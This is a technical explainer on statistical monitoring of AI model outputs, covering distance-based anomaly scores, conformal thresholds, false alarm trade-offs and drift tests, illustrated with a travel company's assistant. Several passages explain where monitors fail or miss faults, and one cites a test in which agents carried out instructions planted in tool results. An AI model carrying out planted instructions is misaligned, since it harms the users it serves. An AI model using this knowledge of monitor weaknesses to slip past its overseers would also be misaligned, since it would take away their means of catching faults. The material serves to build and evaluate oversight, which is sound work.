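A single centre can be a bad summary of approved replies that form separate groups. If refund replies all lie within 1 unit of (−5, 0) and an equal number of delay replies all lie within 1 unit of (5, 0), the centre of the whole cloud is (0, 0). A garbled reply at (0, 0) gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0, although the nearest approved reply is at least 4 units away.

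One solution is to give each group its own centre and use the distance to the nearest one. The usual form of this method, described in *MahaVar* (2026), assumes that every group is Gaussian and that all groups have the same covariance. It also requires the reference examples to be sorted into groups. When the groups don't fit these assumptions, rescaling the embeddings can help. Mahalanobis++ rescales every embedding to length 1 before measuring distance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) uses an adjustable rescaling, tuned on normal examples alone, which did better than fixed rescalings in most settings. It also found that how well detection works depends strongly on which network produces the embeddings.

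Another solution is to keep all the reference points and measure the distance to the k-th closest:

s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest reference embedding. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) tested this score on images, with all embeddings rescaled to length 1. The method makes no assumption about the cloud's shape. With k = 1, the garbled reply at (0, 0) scores at least 4, while a new refund reply in a crowded part of its group scores close to 0. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) chose a nearest-neighbour score for this reason, since different kinds of software flaw form separate groups in its data.

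Choosing k involves a trade-off. If k is 1 and a reviewer has approved one bad reply by mistake, every similar reply will pass. If k is 10 and only six approved replies concern travelling with a parrot, at least four of the neighbours of a seventh will be about other topics, so it will probably get a high score.

The score also doesn't account for how close together the training examples around an output usually are. Thousands of replies about delays may each lie 0.1 units from their nearest neighbour, while replies about group bookings lie 0.8 units from theirs. A new reply 0.7 units from its nearest neighbour would be unusual among the delay replies and normal among the group booking replies, but it would get the same score in either group.

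### Four neighbourhood measures and one score

T3, the monitor built by Ganguly and colleagues, adjusts for local crowding. It uses four measures that *Forte* (2024) had applied to images. Around each reference point, the monitor draws a ball just large enough to reach the point's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, so balls are small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. It also draws a ball around each new text, reaching to that text's k-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts in the batch. For a new text y:

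- Precision is 1 if y lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain y, divided by k times the number of reference points.
- Recall is the share of reference points that lie inside y's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if y's ball contains at least one reference point, and 0 otherwise.

(This "recall" is unrelated to the recall of a monitor.)

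For example, suppose the texts are points on a line and k = 1. The reference points are at 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.5, so their balls have radii of 1, 1, 1.5 and 2. The new batch has texts at 1.8, 3.4, 9 and 9.3.

| | Text at 1.8 | Text at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference balls that contain it | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Precision | 1 | 0 |
| Density | 0.5 | 0 |
| Radius of its own ball | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0 |
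| Coverage | 1 | 0 |

T3 computes the four measures with three embedding networks, which gives 12 numbers for each text. To turn these into one score, it fits a second model to the numbers from safe texts only. The researchers tried both a Gaussian mixture and a one-class support vector machine. The mixture describes the safe texts as a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, and the score rises as the density under the mixture falls. The support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the safe texts. T3 gets the numbers for safe texts by splitting the reference set into halves and comparing one with the other, because a text compared with a set that contains it would look too normal.

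The second model learns which values are normal, so a higher value doesn't always count as a better fit. When both sets come from the same distribution, a new text lies inside k reference balls on average. A text inside far more than k balls is also unusual, and the second model can flag it, whereas a plain distance score would rate it as an excellent fit.

Recall and coverage have the drawback of depending on what else is in the batch. If we remove the text at 9.3, the nearest neighbour of the text at 9 becomes the one at 3.4. The ball around the text at 9 grows to a radius of 5.6 and contains the reference point at 4.5. That text's coverage rises from 0 to 1 and its recall from 0 to 0.25, although neither the text nor the reference set has changed.

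T3 relies heavily on these two measures. When Ganguly and colleagues dropped them and set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful texts, the false alarm rate rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35% on four test sets. A benchmark contains many harmful texts of the same kind, which can be each other's neighbours, like the texts at 9 and 9.3. In live traffic a harmful text may be the only one in its batch, so I expect these measures to help less there.

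### Features that do not separate the groups

All of these scores depend on the embedding containing the relevant information. Li and colleagues tested this with image classifiers, using their internal features as embeddings. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. Fur or ears are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

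To measure how common this problem is, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. For each network and each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier to tell the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. No real monitor could do this, because it would need labelled examples of faults that have not yet occurred. If even this "oracle" makes errors, the features probably do not separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the shortfall from an AUROC of 1 irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a linear classifier could miss a curved boundary that another method would find.

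The problem shrinks slowly as networks get larger. The largest network tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had an oracle shortfall of over 5 percentage points on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of categories that ImageNet lacks.

The travel company faces a similar risk if its embedding captures a reply's topic and tone but not its numbers. "You can claim within 90 days of travel" and "You must claim before travel" might then have almost the same embedding, and no distance formula could separate them.

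### Useful features among irrelevant ones

The oracle often did much better than the Mahalanobis distance on the same features, so missing information can't be the only problem. Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to irrelevant features, which add variation to the distance without helping separate the groups.

Measuring distance over many features can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose the features of a normal output are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault shifts one feature by 3. If the monitor measures only that feature, the AUROC is 0.97. If it measures 1,000 features, the squared distance of a normal output averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45. The fault raises that average by only 9, so the AUROC falls to about 0.56.

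The researchers estimated how much a monitor would improve if its designers knew which features to use. They reduced the features to their main directions of variation, calculated from familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For two of the four networks, it narrowed the gap to the oracle by nearly as much as better use of the features could.

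An operator can't make this selection in advance, because the best features differ from one kind of unfamiliar image to another. For one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection considerably worse on close-up textures and on photographs of plants and animals. The relative distance doesn't solve this problem, because its weights also have to be set without examples of the faults. On ImageNet-OOD, it improved detection little or not at all for the two stronger networks.

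The Mahalanobis distance uses a covariance matrix to weight features, which can improve detection or make it worse. In one comparison by Ganguly and colleagues, between 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, it had an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.733 for straight-line distance. But with ImageNet features, Li and colleagues found that detection steadily improved as they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike, even though the fit to the training data got worse.

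These results are compatible. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the Mahalanobis distance doubles vertical deviations and halves horizontal ones. This makes faults easier to detect if they move replies vertically, but harder if they move replies horizontally.

In practice, the monitor can't fully amplify deviations in directions where the training data varies little. An embedding of 1,024 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 525,000 distinct entries, and inverting the matrix greatly magnifies errors in the smallest variances. Engineers therefore usually add a small constant to every variance. For example, if a direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, its variance is 0.0001, and an output that deviates by 0.1 is 10 standard deviations out. Adding 0.01 to the variance reduces that score to 0.1/√0.0101, or about 1.

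*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores both fail when normal and abnormal outputs vary very little in the directions that would distinguish them. Directions in which outputs vary widely dominate the nearest-neighbour score, and the added constant stops the Mahalanobis distance from correcting for this. The theorem doesn't rule out that other kinds of score could work, and it doesn't apply when the embedding spreads evenly in all directions.

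### When the abnormal group scores as more normal

The failures described so far push the AUROC down towards 0.5. It can also fall below 0.5, as it did when the house numbers were scored by likelihood. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) studied how this happens with distances.

Saghir ran texts through a small language model and recorded nine features of its internal processing, such as how much the representation changes direction from one layer to the next. The reference set was about 250 ordinary tweets, and the abnormal items were hateful tweets. Saghir matched the two groups for length, because a length difference alone can look like detection, and then compared two ways of using the features. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 on new tweets, so the features contained some information about hatefulness. The Mahalanobis distance,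 using the same features and tweets, reached only 0.444. Chance is 0.5, so the distance rated hateful tweets as less abnormal than ordinary ones slightly more often than not.

One might expect the hateful tweets to lie closer to the reference centre. In fact their average position was farther away. To see how both things can be true, take a group of outputs with a single feature z. Let μ be the centre of the reference set and ν the centre of the group. Then

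z − μ = (z − ν) + (ν − μ).

Squaring this gives three terms:

(z − μ)² = (z − ν)² + 2(z − ν)(ν − μ) + (ν − μ)².

Now average over the group. The middle term disappears, because deviations from a group's own centre average to zero. The first term becomes the group's variance, and the last is the same for every member. So

average squared distance = (ν − μ)² + variance of the group.

A group can therefore have a low average distance despite an unusual centre, as long as its members are similar enough to one another.

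Suppose the reference centre is 0, four normal replies lie at −4, −2, 2 and 4, and four abnormal replies lie at 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.

| | Normal replies | Abnormal replies |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 2 |
| Squared distance of the centre | 0 | 4 |
| Variance | 10 | 0.625 |
| Average squared distance | 10 | 4.625 |

In the 16 possible pairs of an abnormal and a normal reply, the abnormal one is farther from 0 in only 4, so the AUROC of the distance is 0.25. A classifier that had learned from labels that higher values are more suspicious would rank by z itself. It would rank the abnormal reply higher in 10 of the 16 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.625. Distance could fail like this if a fault made the assistant answer many questions with slight variations on one bland apology. Approved replies cover topics from ferries to fare codes, so many of them would be farther from the centre than the apologies.

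With several features, the same derivation gives

E[(z − μ)ᵀP(z − μ)] = (ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + tr(PC),

where P is the inverse of the reference covariance (with a small constant added to the variances), C is the covariance of the group, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last term measures the group's spread in units of the reference set's spread. For the hateful tweets, the first term was 0.382 higher than for normal tweets and the last was 2.075 lower, so their average squared distance was 1.693 lower.

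An average does not determine how items rank, so Saghir also tested the explanation directly. Saghir moved the hateful tweets' feature points away from their own centre until they were as spread out as the normal tweets, which raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. Spam messages were more spread out than normal messages, and matching their spread lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. Spread clearly affects the ranking, but this adjustment can't be used to correct the scores because it requires knowing which items are abnormal.

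Flipping the sign of the monitor's score would not work either, because it would raise the result for hateful tweets from 0.444 to 0.556 but lower the result for spam from 0.742 to 0.258. A two-sided score, similar in idea to the typicality test, raised the result for another set of toxic comments from 0.468 to 0.502 but worsened the detection of spam and jailbreaks.

The reversal appeared again in toxic comments from a news site plug-in (0.467) and in ironic tweets (0.435), where the distance to the ten nearest neighbours was also reversed (0.415). But ten further comparisons showed no clear reversal, and five of them were clearly above chance. All the language models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

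Compactness might also explain some puzzling results from Ganguly and colleagues. On six collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, the plain Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 0.22 and 0.54, and the nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs below 0.5 on four. The safe examples covered a wide range of tasks, while the harmful requests in such collections are often short and alike. Ganguly and colleagues didn't measure the spread of each group, so this is only a guess.

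Distance scores work much better when the abnormal items differ in topic. Saghir also measured nearest-neighbour distances between ordinary embeddings, averaged over the tokens of each text. Sports news scored an AUROC of 0.904 against a reference set of world news, but 27 new kinds of banking question scored only 0.573 against a reference set of 50 other kinds. Toxic conversations scored 0.302 when compared with non-toxic ones. A travel company could reasonably expect such a monitor to flag a soup recipe, but would need separate evidence before relying on it to flag an abusive reply about a refund.

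## How is the alarm threshold set?

Operators usually have to set the threshold without examples of future faults, so the standard rule uses only the scores of normal replies in a calibration set. The travel company follows this rule. With 10,000 calibration replies and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, it puts the threshold between the 100th and 101st highest scores.

The company must keep the calibration replies out of the reference set, because a monitor gives lower scores to the examples it was built from than to similar new ones. In a nearest-neighbour monitor, a reply already in the reference set is at distance 0 from its nearest neighbour. A threshold based on such scores would be far too low, and ordinary replies would constantly set off false alarms.

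Allowing more false alarms raises recall. When Feng and colleagues combined a guard model with a perplexity score, average recall on unfamiliar kinds of failure was 36.0% at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, 43.1% at 1% and 48.2% at 2%.

### Turning a score into a p-value

The conformal p-value expresses the same rule on a scale from 0 to 1. For a new reply x and n calibration replies,

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1).

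If 4 of 999 calibration replies score at least as high as the new reply, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a chosen level α, such as 0.01.

The probability of an alarm on a normal reply is then at most α. A new normal reply and the 999 calibration replies are 1,000 draws from the same source, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank by score, and its chance of being in the top ten is 1%. This is true however good the score is. A monitor that scored replies by drawing random numbers would also have a false alarm rate of 1%, but its recall would be only 1%.

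The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new normal example must be interchangeable, with none in a special position (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*). Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The operator must also fix the score before calibrating, so a new embedding network or reference set requires a new calibration.

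The words "at least as high" matter when many items share a score. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate how likely emails were to be phishing, and its ratings took only 11 different values. A threshold tuned in the usual way for a 1% false alarm rate flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. The tuning set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain the gap, so the likely cause is a block of tied scores at the threshold. The conformal rule flags a tied block only if the whole block fits within the target. It flagged 0.8% of legitimate emails, but the share of phishing emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, whose ratings took ten values, that share fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

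### How many calibration replies are enough?

With n calibration replies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when a reply scores higher than all of them. With 99 calibration replies, the minimum is 0.01, so a monitor with α set to 0.005 would never raise an alarm, however strange the reply.

A small calibration set also makes the false alarm rate uncertain. The 1% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the company might have collected, but it has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the distribution of the true rate for a continuous score:

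true false alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

| Calibration replies | Smallest p-value | Standard deviation of the true rate when α is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 points |

If a company uses 1,000 calibration replies to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, there is about a 7% chance that the true rate is above 1.5%. At 100,000 replies a day, a rate that high would mean over 1,500 false alarms a day instead of 1,000 until the company recalibrates.

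A company that wants more certainty can require 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the target, α. The most cautious threshold available is the highest calibration score. It is too low only if all n calibration replies miss the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that probability below 5%, the company needs 59 replies for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this rule to monitors that read a language model's internal activations to predict unsafe actions by AI agents. One test had only 23 independent safe examples for calibration. Even a 10% target needs 29, so Gao set no threshold.

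Ten replies from one conversation give the company less information than ten replies from different conversations, because replies in the same conversation are not independent. A conversation is also more likely than a single reply to trigger a false alarm. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a conversation with ten replies would have a 9.6% chance of at least one. A company that reviews whole conversations should therefore calibrate the threshold on the highest score in each conversation.

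### When live replies differ from the calibration set

Suppose 5.5% of normal refund replies score above the threshold, but only 0.5% of other normal replies do. If refunds make up 10% of traffic, the overall false alarm rate is

0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%.

If a storm raises the share of refunds to 40%, as in the earlier example, the rate becomes 2.5%. Bista and colleagues measured a similar effect with a small language model trained to detect phishing. They calibrated it to flag 1% of legitimate emails from one collection, but it flagged 2.1% of those from another.

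If the company knows how the mix has changed, it can reweight the calibration set. Each refund reply would get a weight of 4 and every other reply a weight of 2/3, which restores the 1% rate. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that this works only if normal replies of each kind still look the same and the calibration set contains every kind.

### A thousand false alarms for four or five true ones

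Even a perfectly calibrated threshold can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose 10 of the travel company's 100,000 daily replies are bad, the false alarm rate is 1%, and recall is 45%, about the best average that Feng and colleagues achieved on unfamiliar failures. Then

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000,

true alarms = 0.45 × 10 = 4.5.

Only about one alarm in 220 is true. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend over 33 hours a day to find four or five bad replies.

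The share of alarms that are true is the monitor's precision. If π is the share of replies that are bad, R the recall and F the false alarm rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The same monitor would have a precision of 98% on a benchmark in which half the replies are bad, but at the travel company its precision is 0.4%. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of systems for detecting compromised or misbehaving AI agents. Where test sets mixed normal and abnormal cases, between 16% and 86% were abnormal, and no evaluation varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then calculated that one of their own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would have a precision of only 7.6% if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%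 depending on the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

The travel company would need a false alarm rate of about 0.0045%, or one normal reply in 22,000, for half of its alarms to be true at the same 45% recall. Its 10,000 calibration replies are too few to set a threshold that strict, and such a threshold would probably reduce recall to well below 45%.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

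Instead of fixing the false alarm rate, the company can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of m replies and a target of α, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kα/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and flag the k replies with the smallest p-values.

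Suppose a batch has ten replies, the target is 20%, and the four smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.045, 0.055 and 0.09. Their limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. If the remaining p-values are all above 0.2, the largest k that works is 3, so the procedure flags three replies. It flags the second reply, even though its p-value of 0.045 is over its limit of 0.04, because the third p-value is within its limit.

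The conformal p-values in a batch are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be unusually low, every new reply looks more abnormal. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target, on average over calibration sets.

This control can greatly reduce recall. With 100,000 replies and a 20% target, the limit for the k-th smallest p-value is k × 0.000002. The company's smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, so the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 50 replies outscore the whole calibration set. About ten normal replies outscore it on an average day. Even if all ten bad replies do too, the total is only about 20, so on most days the procedure flags nothing. With 50,000 calibration replies, only ten replies would have to outscore the whole set, but nearly all the bad replies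 would have to be among them.

Bates and colleagues measured recall on standard datasets, with 10% abnormal items in each test and a target of 20%. They also tried stricter p-values, designed to be valid for at least 90% of calibration sets rather than only on average.

| Data | Recall, ordinary p-values | Recall, stricter p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 67.9% | 61.1% |
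| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% |

On another collection, both versions had almost zero recall. A batch with no alarms counts as having no false discoveries, so a monitor can meet its target by raising no alarms. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can produce a result, which is acceptable for a nightly review but too late to block a reply, so continuous monitoring requires different rules.

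### What AUROC leaves out

A monitor with a high AUROC can still catch nothing at a usable threshold, as in the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.95. The reason is that AUROC is the average recall over every possible false alarm rate, from 0 to 100%:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ R(f) df,

where R(f) is the recall at false alarm rate f. A company that can afford a rate of at most 1% uses only the first hundredth of this range, which contributes at most 0.01 to the total.

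Gao tested monitors on agents that read tool results containing planted instructions. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out a planted instruction. Gao had planned for 40 such cases, so the test can't establish the monitor's recall precisely, but zero out of 38 is clearly poor. Two other monitors in the same test were miscalibrated, with false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds intended to give 10%.

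### Two opposite meanings of "FPR95"

Many papers also report a number called FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which group the researchers call "positive":

- If abnormal items are positive, FPR95 is the share of normal items that the monitor flags when it catches 95% of abnormal ones. Ganguly and colleagues use this convention.
- If normal items are positive, FPR95 is the share of abnormal items that the monitor misses when it accepts 95% of normal ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses this one.

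A monitor's FPR95, its false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, depends on whether normal or abnormal items count as positives. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and abnormal scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, both normally distributed. A threshold that catches 95% of abnormal items flags 61% of normal ones, so FPR95 is 61% if abnormal items are the positives. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal items misses 25% of abnormal ones, so FPR95 is 25% if normal items are the positives.

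Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers don't state which convention they use. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that use different conventions cite one another without clarifying the difference. Readers should therefore check the definition before comparing figures. Neither convention gives a threshold the travel company could use, since even accepting 95% of normal replies would mean 5,000 false alarms a day.

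### Why known failures make a monitor look better

Researchers can set a threshold to catch 95% of abnormal items only if they already have those items. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks often fit a separate threshold to each abnormal test set, while an operator must choose one threshold for everything. They tested ODIN, a detection method that uses an image classifier's confidence, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal data. ODIN flagged 4.7% of the normal photographs when the threshold was fitted to one set of abnormal images, and 4.4% when it was fitted to another. With a single threshold fitted to a separate collection of abnormal images, it flagged 19.6%.

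Choosing the best-scoring version of a monitor adds to the problem, because a version can score well by chance. Suppose the company tries 20 versions on 50 known bad replies, and every version has a true recall of 45%. Each version's measured recall will typically differ from that by about 7 points. If these errors are independent, the highest measured recall will be about 58%.

Testing the winner on fresh examples of the same faults would remove that luck, but wouldn't show how the monitor handles a new kind of fault. For example, Li and colleagues found that the features that best revealed one set of unfamiliar images made others harder to detect. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on normal data, or on kinds of abnormal data left out of the final test, and then using the same threshold for every test set.

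### Weighing misses against reviews

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If a review costs c and a missed bad reply costs m, the daily cost at a given threshold is approximately

c × (false alarms) + m × (missed bad replies).

This leaves out the few reviews of true alarms and assumes that a reviewer prevents the harm. The table uses invented recall figures for the travel company, with 10 bad replies a day and reviews at €2 each.

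| False alarm rate | Recall | Daily cost if a miss costs €500 | Daily cost if a miss costs €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | €4,200 | €40,200 |
| 1% | 45% | €4,750 | €29,500 |
| 5% | 70% | €11,500 | €25,000 |

The strictest threshold is cheapest when a miss costs €500, and the loosest is cheapest when it costs €5,000. In practice the company has to guess its recall on future faults and the number of bad replies, so the calculation is only as accurate as those guesses. It may be more realistic to start from the number of alarms that staff can review. If they can review 600 a day, the false alarm rate can be at most about 0.6%.

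The company can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. Bista and colleagues let an item pass if its p-value is above 0.10, send it to an analyst if p is between 0.01 and 0.10, and send it to a specialist if p is between 0.005 and 0.01. At or below 0.005, the system blocks the item automatically, but staff can reverse the block. Out of 100,000 normal replies, about 500 would be wrongly blocked, 500 would go needlessly to specialists and 9,000 to analysts, so the travel company would need a stricter limit for the analyst tier.

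### Combining two scores

A monitor may compute both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, which have different scales. If perplexities are around 7 and distances range from 50 to 100, their sum depends almost entirely on distance. A weighted sum can correct this. Feng and colleagues use one, and they choose the weight without looking at unfamiliar failures.

Another option is to convert each score to a conformal p-value, so that 0.01 means the same for both. The company could then raise an alarm if either p-value is at or below 0.005. This keeps the combined false alarm rate at or below 1%, however the scores are related. But if both scores tend to flag the same normal replies, the combined rate will be below 1%, and the company will lose recall unnecessarily.

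*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) combines several scores using a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that allows for any dependence between the scores. For two scores and a 1% target, this version raises an alarm if either p-value is at most 0.0033 or both are at most 0.0067. It can therefore catch a reply that is moderately unusual on both scores, such as one with two p-values of 0.006, which the simpler rule would miss.

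Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, is riskier because its standard threshold assumes the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that even weak dependence can raise the false alarm rate when a test combines many p-values. They consider a large batch of normal items whose p-values are related only through a shared calibration set. If the batch is three times the size of that set, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time.

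The company can avoid assumptions about dependence by calibrating the combined score directly. It could take the smaller of the two p-values for each reply in a second set of normal replies, then set the threshold so that 1% of these minimums fall below it. This requires more approved replies, but the conformal guarantee then applies to the combined score as it would to any other fixed score.

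## How is drift found in a batch of outputs that each look normal?

Suppose a word appears in 2 of every 1,000 replies one month and in 5.5 of every 1,000 the next, the same 175% rise that OpenAI measured for "goblin". No single reply is abnormal, but comparing enough replies from each month can reveal the change.

How many are enough depends on how much the counts vary by chance. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂ and the company samples n replies from each month, the observed difference has a standard error of

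SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n ).

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. To achieve this, it raises an alarm when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to catch a real change 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors. Solving for n gives

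n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × 0.00747 / 0.0035² ≈ 4,800.

In samples of this size, the word would appear about 10 times in the first month and 26 times in the second. The travel company's assistant writes 4,800 replies in just over an hour.

This calculation assumes that someone already suspects the word. If the company tested 10,000 words at the 5% level, about 500 would set off an alarm by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the level by the number of tests. The company would then need about 17,800 replies from each month to detect the same change with the same power.

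### Length, tone and other simple features

The company can also compare features that every reply has, such as its length. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, do this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible value t of a feature, the test takes the share of texts in each batch with a value of t or less. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|.

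In one experiment, a Llama 3 model wrote 3,000 fictional book reviews. It then wrote 3,000 more with an added instruction that described the model as dark and sad and told it to ignore that description. The new reviews looked ordinary when read one by one, but their average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.584 to 0.420, and the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶. Describing the model as bright and happy also lowered the average, to 0.480, so a detected shift is a poor guide to its cause.

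These tests miss any change that does not affect the chosen features. If the features are length and tone, for example, the tests can miss a wrong refund rule, because outputs that state it can be as long and as cheerful as those that state the right one.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole replies. It needs a kernel, which is a function k that gives a higher value to a pair of replies the more similar they are. If x and x′ are old replies and y and y′ are new ones, then

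MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Some authors call this the squared MMD. The first two terms are the average similarity within each batch, and the last is twice the average similarity between batches. When the distributions are the same, the terms cancel.

For example, suppose the assistant answers "Can I change my ticket?" with either "yes" or "no", and the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. In March, 80% of the answers are "yes", and in June 60% are. Two March answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two June answers match with probability 0.52, and a March answer matches a June answer with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, even though both answers were common in both months.

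A finite sample gives a value above or below zero even when nothing has changed, so the company needs a threshold. It can get one from a permutation test, which pools the two batches, splits them at random into two new batches of the original sizes, and recomputes the MMD. After 999 such splits, the company raises an alarm if the original value ranks among the top 5% of all 1,000 values. As with conformal p-values, this works because the labels "March" and "June" would be interchangeable if nothing had changed.

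The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. The kernel in the example can detect any difference with enough samples, but it is useless for long replies because two long replies are almost never identical. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) instead counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. On compressed or watermarked language models, with 25 prompts and 10 replies to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level.

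This kernel misses changes in how words are paired, because it depends only on how common each token is at each position. Suppose half the correct replies are "Flexible: refundable" and half are "Basic: nonrefundable". If the assistant swaps the second words, every reply becomes wrong, but each word is as common in its position as before, so the MMD is 0. The kernel can also make a small change look large. If every reply starts with an extra "Sure", all the other words move one position and few of them still match.

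### Training a classifier to tell the batches apart

Another approach is to let a classifier find the difference:

1. Label the old replies 0 and the new replies 1.
2. Train a classifier on half of each batch to predict the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If the batches come from the same distribution, the classifier can only perform at chance level. Its accuracy on n held-out replies will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 50%/√n. With 2,000 replies, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 51.8% is significant at the 5% level.

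A classifier can combine many weak clues, and the company can examine which ones it used. The classifier may have recognized June replies only by the June dates they mention. The test misses differences that the classifier cannot learn from the available examples.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of rare changes. A classifier that learned to look only for "goblin" would be right 50.175% of the time, because nearly all replies from both months lack the word. By the calculation above, the company would need about 500,000 held-out replies to distinguish that accuracy from guessing. Comparing the classifier's average output for the two batches would be far more sensitive.

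### The Fréchet distance for images

Researchers who build image generators usually compare batches with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), introduced in 2017. They embed each image with Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and describe each batch by the mean and covariance of its embeddings. If the means are μ and ν and the covariance matrices are A and B, then

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + tr( A + B − 2(AB)^½ ).

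With only one number per image, this reduces to

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

If the mean goes from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, the distance is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.

FID detects shifts in the average image and in how much images vary. *MIND* (2026) points out that two very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. For example, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an FID of 0 from a distribution that takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability.

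FID is also biased upwards in small samples, a problem that *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) studies. An Inception embedding has 2,048 numbers. If these were independent with variance 1, the first term alone would add about 2 to the FID between two batches of 2,048 images from the same source. A monitor can allow for this bias by keeping the batch size fixed and setting its threshold from pairs of normal batches.

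### What critics say about image metrics

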